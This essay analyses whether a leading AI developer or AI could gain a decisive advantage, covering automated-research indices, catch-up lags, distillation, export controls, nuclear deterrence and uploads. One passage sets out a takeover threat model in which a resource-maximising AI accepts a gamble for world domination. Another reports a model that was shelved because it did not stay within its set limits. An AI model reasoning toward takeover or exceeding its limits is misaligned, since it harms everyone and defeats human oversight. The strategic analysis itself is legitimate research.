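Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. According to Tadepalli, Favaro and Wright built the index by sorting the company's work on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it took, and rating how far AI had automated it.

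Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the overall shares, without the list of tasks or the rating for each one, so outsiders can't check whether the ratings were biased in the models' favor. But a consistent bias would have raised the February ratings too, so the rise since then is probably better evidence than the level itself.

If Claude took over 26 per cent of the work completely and the staff did the remaining 74 per cent at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people still have to supervise it. To double the pace this way, AI would have to free half of the staff's time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical and safety document for the model it released in September 2026, accordingly reports no sustained doubling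 of the pace of progress due to AI.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much more productive AI research becomes when AI models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale of ability. They calculate that progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each point raises productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with a fourfold gain at 15 per cent.

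Cunningham and colleagues' estimate relies on rough reports of how much AI helps engineers, and software engineers often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. It also describes research that people still largely run. Tadepalli instead extrapolates from how quickly AI has been getting cheaper and more capable. The two results are compatible, because the loop could be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

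There is little outside evidence on whole research projects, and it is less favorable to the AI. In a July 2026 paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

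Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. But the result fits Tadepalli's model, in which AI gets very good at part of the work while the rest still depends on people. If AI lacks the judgement to tell which results are meaningful, a laboratory might automate nearly all of its staff hours and still need a few people to decide what to do next.

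### When the follower starts

If the leader does get past this and automates all its research, how far ahead it ends up depends on r and on how soon a follower does the same. The table applies Eth and Davidson's formula to two developers, assuming equal numbers of chips, a first doubling that takes a month, and no copying. It shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's when the follower starts and a year after the leader started.

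| r | Follower one month late: at its start | Follower one month late: after a year | Follower six months late: at its start | Follower six months late: after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.2 | 14 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 64 | 64 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 9.6 | 150 | 13,000 |

When r is below 1, the leader's advantage starts to shrink on the day the follower starts, so the leader would have to use it quickly. When r is above 1, the advantage grows even if the follower makes no mistakes, so the leader can wait. But a one-month delay and a six-month delay lead to such different results that r alone is a poor predictor of who wins. The lead times between developers, and how fast rivals can copy each other, matter at least as much.

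Better software may not increase power proportionally either. Cunningham and colleagues, like Reed, think that AI could improve rapidly at AI research without getting much better at other work. A leader whose software is 13,000 times better by the measure in the table might then have AI that is extraordinary at AI research but fairly ordinary at military command.

The objection about computing power also affects who is likely to win. Being first to automate research is an advantage if AI labour can largely replace experiments. Otherwise the pace depends on chips, and the first developer to automate may not have the most. Suppose a follower starts six months late but has three times as many chips and progresses three times as fast. It catches up three months after it starts, and then pulls ahead.

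## How fast rivals have caught up

Earlier technology races, and the record of AI developers since 2023, give some idea of how long a follower usually takes to catch up.

### Bombs, satellites and spinning machines

Bostrom cites past projects in which the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of its rivals. According to Grace's summary, these were largely bomb and space projects. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949.

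The length of a lead can depend on what counts as catching up. The United States set off its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, but it didn't test a two-stage design like the American one until November 1955, three years after the American test.

Kokotajlo uses the Soviet atomic bomb as an example of a lead that survived spying. Spies gave the Soviet Union much of the design, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Larks points out that a country breaking away from a shared nuclear project would need its own reactors and fissile material, while a country leaving a shared AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives. The country would still need chips to run what it stole, but it could skip most of the work that took the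 Soviet Union so long.

Britain banned the export of its early textile machines and the emigration of workers who knew how to build them. As Kokotajlo recalls the story, spies and entrepreneurs dodged the customs officials and took blueprints and expertise abroad. One emigrant, Samuel Slater, left an English cotton mill for the United States in 1789, having memorized the designs, and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Richard Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so Britain was still almost 20 years ahead of America in this technology. It is hard to tell how much of that delay the bans caused, since America also had few people who could build such machines.

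Technologies also spread without theft. In a contribution to Grace's summary, Christiano argues that a technology is worth more the more widely people use it, so a small group that has one usually sells or leases it. In a war, the group might hold back for fear of arming an enemy. Even then, he expects allies to share the technology until at most a handful of competing factions remain.

### Changes at the top since GPT-4

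Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead on its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Before that, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, more than three times as long as any model since.

The index draws on over 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. A model takes the lead when it outscores every earlier model by any margin. For example, GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 in October 2025 with a score about half a point higher, although each score was uncertain by several points.

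Epoch counts models rather than companies, though, and a company's new model can displace its own previous one. By Epoch's dates and scores, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led for a combined 194 days, starting in September 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then led for about three weeks, followed by four OpenAI models in a row until November 2025. OpenAI therefore led for all but about three weeks of those 14 months, even though its individual models rarely led for long.

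A company can also lead for a long time by a small margin. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI also found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead is about seven weeks of progress. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 was ahead by 167 to 164. Software engineering is a large part of AI research, so it isn't obvious which company was ahead in the way that matters for self-improvement.

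### How far behind open-weight models are

A leading American developer's nearest rival is usually another American developer. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, show how long a capability takes to spread more widely. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for noise in the tests, they recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of the results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

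This test favors the follower. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Six or seven months therefore seems a better estimate of how long followers take to match the leader than four months, which is how long they take to get so close that the tests can't reliably distinguish the two.

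Skill at cyberattacks matters more than general test scores to a leader who hopes to disable its rivals. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for older closed models with a similar success rate. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

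AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had never been at the frontier of cyber skills. So V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on this long task, and the upper end of AISI's range describes only GLM-5.2. AISI treats the long task as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

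Comparisons like these show how old a closed model was when a follower matched it, but not how long the follower will need to match the newest one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. GLM-5.2 had not matched either. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, though probably better than any other open-weight model at the time.

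The newer figures are at the upper end of AISI's range. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 scored as well on cyber tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A month before, Epoch had found that open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

### Whether the gap is closing

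In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, argue that followers are getting faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

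Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But a fall from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and 6 is less than a halving, and three eras chosen in hindsight are weak evidence of a trend. The tests may also overstate how far rivals have caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the tests the analysts chose, but the analysts still prefer Fable for their daily work.

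Their account of the eras is more useful than the trend. One company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, the others work out what it did and catch up, and then some company jumps ahead again. If that's right, the gap will seem to widen just after a jump and narrow a few months later.

This may be why reports about China disagree so much. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, though the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a general test, down from about 9 per cent in May. Only three of the 15 highest-ranked models were Chinese. Later that autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may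 fall behind* gave an estimate that the lag might grow to nine months, from between three and six. The LiveBench figure is weaker evidence about lead times, because a percentage gap on one test is hard to convert into months.

Comparisons between rivals can also mix up different skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that in May Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. His estimate was for the most dangerous cyber capabilities, however, and a model can do well on general benchmarks while remaining far behind on those.

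Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep describing China as catching up, although evaluations have consistently shown its models behind. A follower that stays seven months behind a fast-moving leader will keep releasing impressive models, and each can look like the one that closes the gap.

### How followers catch up

Many followers have far fewer chips than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai, maker of the GLM models) combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how such companies stay as close to the leaders as they do.

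Rivals can learn from what the leaders publish, and sometimes just from seeing that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI announced o1, several other companies built reasoning models within months. But even a rival that knew exactly how a new model worked would have to train its own, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. The leader can also copy ideas from the rival, especially if the rival publishes its models.

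Researchers who change jobs take unpublished know-how with them, but they move both to and from the leading companies, and the leaders can pay more. According to Ho, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. Hiring therefore probably helps the leaders at least as much as their rivals.

Training on the outputs of the leader's model, usually called distillation, favours the follower much more clearly. When DeepSeek used R1 to train a smaller model this way, the smaller model scored 94 per cent on a mathematics test and 62 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 97 and 72. Quality falls as the copy shrinks, and one less than a twentieth the size of R1 scored only 34 per cent on the science questions.

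Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of output. Ho reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing something similar. He guesses that distillation lets a follower reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing, but doubts that it makes up for a tenfold disadvantage. Distillation also doesn't replace the trial-and-error training that reasoning models need, and it can't by itself put a follower ahead.

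Stealing a model's trained parameters would close the gap at once, because the thief would not have to train anything. But the thief would get only that version, and the leader would go on to build the next. If capability doubled every four months and the thief made no progress, the leader's model would be twice as capable as the thief's after four months. If the stolen model could do AI research, it would help the thief keep up, but only as far as the thief's supply of chips allowed.

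Finally, reaching a given level of capability takes less computing power as methods improve. If training becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, which is Tadepalli's estimate for AI efficiency in general, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about two and a half years. The actual lags are much shorter, so followers must be gaining a lot from distillation and copied ideas, or using more computing power for their best models than their total budgets suggest. DeepSeek seems to have trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

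### Models the public has not seen

All these lags are based on release dates, but a developer can use a model as soon as it exists. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between OpenAI finishing GPT-4's training and releasing the model. They assume for the sake of argument that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable.

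The lag between public releases matches the real lag if the leader and the follower wait equally long before releasing their models. If the leader waits four months and the follower releases immediately, a public lag of four months means a real lag of eight. Followers that give away their models to win users have good reasons not to wait, so the real lag is probably longer than the public one, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

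Edwards and Emberson also warn that their estimate may be too low. They could include only models with enough public test results, and the leading companies sometimes do not release their most capable models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train them more for the public tests.

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving the earlier model probably hid OpenAI's progress for only a month or two. It is also unclear how useful the shelved model was to OpenAI, since a developer can't safely let a model run much of its research if it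 can't trust the model to stay within its limits.

A withheld model lengthens the lead when it helps build the next one. According to Epoch, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026, though the research itself may be speeding up much less. In November, Epoch tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Ho thought in April that the gains from internal use were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". He expects this to change within a few years, which could widen the gap even if the leader's advantage in chips stays the same.

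### What could lengthen a lead

A leader that wanted to slow down its followers could start by making distillation harder, since distillation seems to help them most. It could keep its best model for itself or sell it only to selected customers. It could also hide the model's reasoning, which gives imitators less to learn from. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware repeats a report that DeepSeek is struggling with such measures. But the harder a company makes its model to imitate, the more it risks annoying or losing paying customers.

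Concentrated computing power may matter even more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold each year. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Ho thinks the gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies had changed little by the spring of 2026, and that this is why the gap in capability had changed little too. If he is right, the present lag of around seven months is a poor guide to what would happen if the leaders pulled much further ahead in chips.

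Export controls are meant to bring that about. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and has recently tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu AI has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough chips. But some restricted chips still reach China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

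Ho expects the controls to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, but is very uncertain about the longer run because China may learn to make enough good chips itself. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks recent Chinese progress already casts doubt on whether the controls work. His evidence is the LiveBench score, but Chinese companies might have scored even higher with more chips.

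### A four-month lag in a faster race

The table shows how much more capable the leader is than the follower for several lags, depending on how fast capability doubles:

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 128 |
| 8 months | 4 | 256 |

METR has found that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can handle, doubles every 131 days, or about four months. At that pace, a follower four months behind has AI that can handle tasks about half as long as the leader's AI can. If the time horizon doubled every month and the lag stayed at four months, the leader's AI could handle tasks 16 times as long as the follower's.

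But the lag might not stay at four months, because faster progress also helps the follower, as Kokotajlo recognised in his correction. If the follower also caught up four times as fast, the lag would shrink to one month and the ratio would return to 2. If the follower still needed three months to train a model, however, the lag would be at least three months and the ratio at least 8.

Past data don't show clearly whether followers speed up along with the leader. Epoch put the average lag of open-weight models at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, which suggests that the lag does not shrink as AI advances. AISI found that it had shrunk, as did Cloutier and colleagues. All three studies cover a period when people did most of the research and the leaders sold access to nearly everything they built. A leader might sell no access to its models during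 a takeoff, and its followers would then lose distillation, probably their best way of keeping up.

Even a ratio of 16 is far below what Christiano thought a small group would need. In 2014, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Today's leaders start with much more money, and a company that spends $40 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's current rate for computing alone, would need only a 250-fold increase to reach the same scale. That is about eight doublings, so a lead of eight months would be enough if capability doubled every month and the company's productivity rose in proportion. But much of what an economy produces depends on factories, land and energy, which better software can't multiply nearly so quickly.

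## Could the leader overcome deterrence and hostile coalitions?

A leader in AI would still face states that could destroy its cities, however far ahead it got. The United States had an easier task in the late 1940s, when no other country had nuclear weapons, and it still did not rule the world.

### The American monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and for most of that time the United States had few bombs. According to declassified government figures, the stockpile held 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Only modified propeller-driven B-29 bombers could deliver them, and the Americans had just a few dozen. The crews would have had to fly from overseas bases through Soviet air defences.

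Some prominent people still wanted to attack. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who at times supported a preventive war, and the mathematician John von Neumann. The LessWrong post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* quotes von Neumann as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

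The United States also tried to turn its monopoly into a world authority by agreement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology, and the great powers would have given up their vetoes over penalties for breaking the rules. Stalin saw that the West could outvote him and refused. If he had accepted, the agency might have become something like a singleton, at least in nuclear matters.

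Readers of Grace's summary disagree about whether an attack would have worked. JoshuaFox thinks the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and replacing the bombs it used before the Soviet Union recovered. Lumifer replies that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. Lumifer is probably right about an attack with 9 or 13 bombs.

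The American nuclear advantage may have peaked after the monopoly ended. Pimpale thinks the advantage lasted until the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union needed years to build bombers that could retaliate. By then Eisenhower's objection to the death toll was a bigger obstacle to an attack than a shortage of bombs.

The monopoly didn't give the United States much leverage short of war either. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June, more than a year before he had a bomb.

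### An AI in the same position

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists reasons a human organisation might not use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. People may not want ever more power, may not choose the option with the highest expected payoff, or may be unsure how strong they are. They also have trouble coordinating, as when conspirators fear each other, and the drawbacks of a takeover may be too great.

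Bostrom thinks many of these restraints would be weaker in an AI. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Larks gives the example of a gamble with equal chances of world domination and destruction. The United States would probably have refused it in 1945, but an AI whose goal was to acquire as many of the universe's resources as possible might accept. If such an AI controlled 1 per cent of the resources, it would choose a 2 per cent chance of getting everything over keeping what it had. An AI with more modest goals would not.

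If a president gives the orders and an AI only carries them out, most of the human restraints remain, but the prospect of mass deaths might not. Dialogue Review imagines a state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone. That would remove Eisenhower's objection, and it might tempt a cautious government as well as a reckless AI.

### What a disarming strike requires

Nuclear deterrence depends on a "secure second strike", the ability to retaliate after an attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI probably won't take this ability away from the major powers. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they described three ways a leader in AI might try to remove it. The leader could destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, cut the enemy leadership off from its forces, or intercept whatever the enemy launches.

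The first would require finding every submarine and every mobile launcher at the same moment. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one might be disastrous for the attacker. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 10 submarines, and the attempts were independent, there would still be an almost 10 per cent chance that at least one survived. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so the attacker couldn't be sure that the 99 per cent was right.

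The defender has a much easier job than the attacker. It can build decoys, move its launchers more often and hide them better, and it doesn't need AI as good as the leader's to do this. Cutting the defender's government off from its forces may not prevent retaliation, because some states have prepared for that. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if the government has been destroyed.

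Missile defence would have to stop any weapons that survived a first strike. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), similarly expects AGI to provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. He concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

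An attacker might, however, accept that some of the enemy's weapons would survive. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that an enemy who believes the United States can limit the damage will take its threats more seriously. Many academics think instead that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons is pointless, because the other 10 per cent would still be devastating. AI could strengthen an attacker's position without ever making a strike safe. How much damage a government would accept is a political judgement that would probably depend on what it expected to happen if it waited.

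### Whether AI could make it affordable

Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives a more detailed economic argument. He thinks a disarming strike is physically possible but has been too expensive. If AI did most of the engineering, a leader could afford enough satellites, underwater drones, missiles and interceptors to carry one out. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

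Pimpale's argument turns on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar spent by the other. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The table shows what happens if AI lowers the leader's costs and the follower's stay the same:

| Fall in the leader's costs | Cost of an interceptor | Leader's spending for each $1 spent on missiles |
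|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 |
| Threefold | $3.3 million | $3.30 |
| Tenfold | $1 million | $1 |
| Hundredfold | $100,000 | $0.10 |

In Pimpale's example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold reduction he predicts would only make the two sides' costs equal. That could still help a leader with a much larger economy, but it wouldn't make defence cheap.

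Even a tenfold reduction looks difficult on the figures he uses. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. AI could mostly automate this work, but even if it did all of it for nothing, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, the companies would also have to cut what they spend on making and launching rockets by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale replies that the parts are overpriced too. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. But some of the remaining cost is welding, assembly and materials, and his forecast doesn't rely on robots.

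The bigger problem is that a follower seven months behind would get the same cheaper engineering seven months later. Its missiles and decoys would then become cheaper too, and the cost ratio would move back towards where it started. A leader that needed five years to build its defences would have the cost advantage for only a small part of that time. Pimpale's argument therefore works only if the leader is several years ahead or has factories that can build a huge arsenal in a few months.

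### Fast and secret advantages

Some advantages might not take years to build. Jim Mitre of RAND told American senators in 2025 that AGI could give a first mover a significant advantage through the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, he asks what the government would do if a company could produce, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. He expects this to upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, which Winter-Levy regards as the hardest part of nuclear security to assess.

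Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a fast takeoff could change their conclusion. In their view, this depends on whether AI gives the leader new military abilities faster than other states can adapt. The most worrying case is probably AI that extracts more from the intelligence data the leader already collects, because rivals might not notice the improvement. Building interceptors or placing sensors throughout the sea would be much harder to hide.

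The Cold War provides a partial precedent. According to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the period between the 1960s and the 1980s, because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter and because the submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The United States was never close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but the episode shows that a nuclear power can take years to fix a serious weakness.

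An advantage that has to stay secret is also less useful for ruling other states. In his blog post, Pimpale separates capabilities that a state can reveal and still use from those that work only while nobody knows about them. A working missile shield belongs to the first group, so the leader could threaten other states with it. A new way of finding hidden launchers mostly belongs to the second, because a rival that learned of it would hide its launchers differently. The leader would have to attack while the method is still secret or give up the advantage.

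That decision would depend largely on an AI's claim. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might well doubt it, and acting on it would mean starting a nuclear war. He might believe an AI that had earned people's trust over several years, but a lead of a few months would leave little time to build that trust.

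### Ruling a state that can still retaliate

The record of rich countries dealing with poorer nuclear powers suggests that a leader would struggle to get its way with nuclear-armed rivals without disarming them. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Neither advantage lets the richer side dictate on matters that the weaker state considers vital. Once both sides can destroy each other's cities, the outcome of a crisis depends less on wealth than on who is willing to take more risk.

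Military superiority often fails even against countries without nuclear weapons, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, complains that people who want to race for a decisive advantage rarely say what the winner would do with it. He describes a United States that could defeat China and its allies in a war, but only with heavy losses. It could demand a lot in negotiations but would still have to compromise. An army of robots might make occupation cheaper than it was in Afghanistan, but the leader would first have to get them into the country without starting a nuclear war.

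Deterrence protects a follower less against being left behind than against conquest. Threatening nuclear retaliation to prevent conquest is believable, but threatening it to make a richer country share its technology or stop growing is much less so, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. North Korea's bombs help keep its government in power, but they haven't made South Korea share its wealth. So a leader that outgrew everyone else, in the way Davidson describes, might gain most of the world's resources while its nuclear-armed rivals remained independent. It would fall short of world domination until it could safely ignore their weapons.

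### When followers would combine

Followers are most likely to pool their resources when they fear the leader more than they fear each other; being behind isn't enough. During the American nuclear monopoly, most of Western Europe sought an alliance with the United States because the Soviet army was closer and more frightening. An AI leader that shared its gains and left its neighbours alone might also attract allies, while one that announced a plan to dictate the future would give everyone else a reason to unite.

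A coalition also needs enough chips to match the leader. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of the world's AI chips and three followers have 20 per cent each. If the followers pool their chips, they have more AI labour than the leader unless the leader's AI is over 1.5 times as efficient as theirs. If efficiency doubles every four months, a lead of just over two months is enough for that. With a seven-month lead, the leader's AI is 3.4 times as efficient, and the followers would need more than three quarters of the world's chips to keep up.

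The leader could also offer one of the followers a separate deal. If it won over one member in this example, it would have 60 per cent of the chips and the others 40. Each follower might therefore worry about being the last to settle, and the leader would have good reason to encourage that worry. A nuclear-armed member might be just as easy to win over with such a deal, even though it would be harder to intimidate.

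A company would face a coalition from the start, since every state has an army and it does not. In the discussion under Grace's summary, diegocaleiro argues that a project need not outproduce the whole world if it can overcome the world's armies. Christiano answers that a team with a billion-dollar budget would be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times more productive. He thinks states are much more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the reverse. That seems right unless a powerful government protects the company, in which case the government may end up as the real leader.

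### Suppliers the leader can't do without

A country that makes something the leader needs can restrain the leader without matching its AI. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips.

Cutting off the leader's chip supply works better the longer the race lasts, because a supplier can stop new deliveries but can't switch off the chips the leader already has. If the leader's stock would otherwise double every year, it would have 71 per cent of the chips it had expected six months after the cutoff, and an eighth after three years. A cutoff could therefore be crippling in a slow takeoff, but it might hardly matter in one that lasted only a few months. Pimpale similarly thinks that attempts to slow the leader, whether by disrupting its supplies or by sabotage, work only if they come early.

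Suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML's chipmaking machines use light sources from its subsidiary in California, and Taiwan relies on American support against China. If the United States were ahead, the countries best placed to restrain it would be ones it protects, and they might have to accept its dominance or lose that protection. They would have far less to lose by acting against China. The supply chain is therefore a much stronger check on a Chinese lead than on an American one, at least until China can make such machines itself.

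### Evidence that would change minds

Prices are probably the best public test of Pimpale's argument. If AI has automated most engineering and the cost of rockets and satellites has fallen only by about half, the cost advantage is too small to support his argument. If interceptors become cheaper than the missiles they stop, people who trust in deterrence should start to worry. Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme, may provide some of these figures before anyone builds superintelligence.

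Evidence about submarines would be more important and harder to get. A navy can test its AI by hunting its own submarines. Repeated success against crews using the best countermeasures would be strong evidence against Winter-Levy and Lalwani, while repeated failure would support them, at least until AI improves again. The navy would have good reasons to keep either result secret.

How quickly armed forces adopt new technology is easier to observe. Winter-Levy expects testing, training and bureaucracy to hold a leader back even if its AI improves overnight. If armies began to put new AI-designed weapons into service within weeks, one of his better arguments would no longer hold. But the leader might gain nothing if followers could deploy new decoys and launchers just as quickly.

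The behaviour of rival governments is a less reliable guide, because a state that builds more launchers, or prepares to fire them at the first warning of an attack, may know about a real weakness or may only fear one. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can do. A government could start a war because it wrongly believed its rival had an advantage.

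## Would the first uploaded minds give a lasting lead?

A laboratory that emulated one skilled person would own a worker it could copy like any other file. Hanson expects many laboratories and investors to do this, without any of them ruling the rest. Carl Shulman, who worked on the question at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks copies of a single mind might trust each other enough to outcompete everyone else.

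### A worker who can be copied

According to Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and the child then needed years of training. A copy of an emulation needs only a computer to run on, and it starts with everything the original knew. Its owner can also save its state when it is rested and alert, and restore that state when it tires from work.

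Running an emulation faster than a human brain has a limited benefit because only the thinking speeds up. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* compares a fast emulation to someone who can fit a year of work into a day, a 365-fold speedup. Time spent waiting for experiments or customers soon limits the whole project, though the emulation can switch to another job while it waits.

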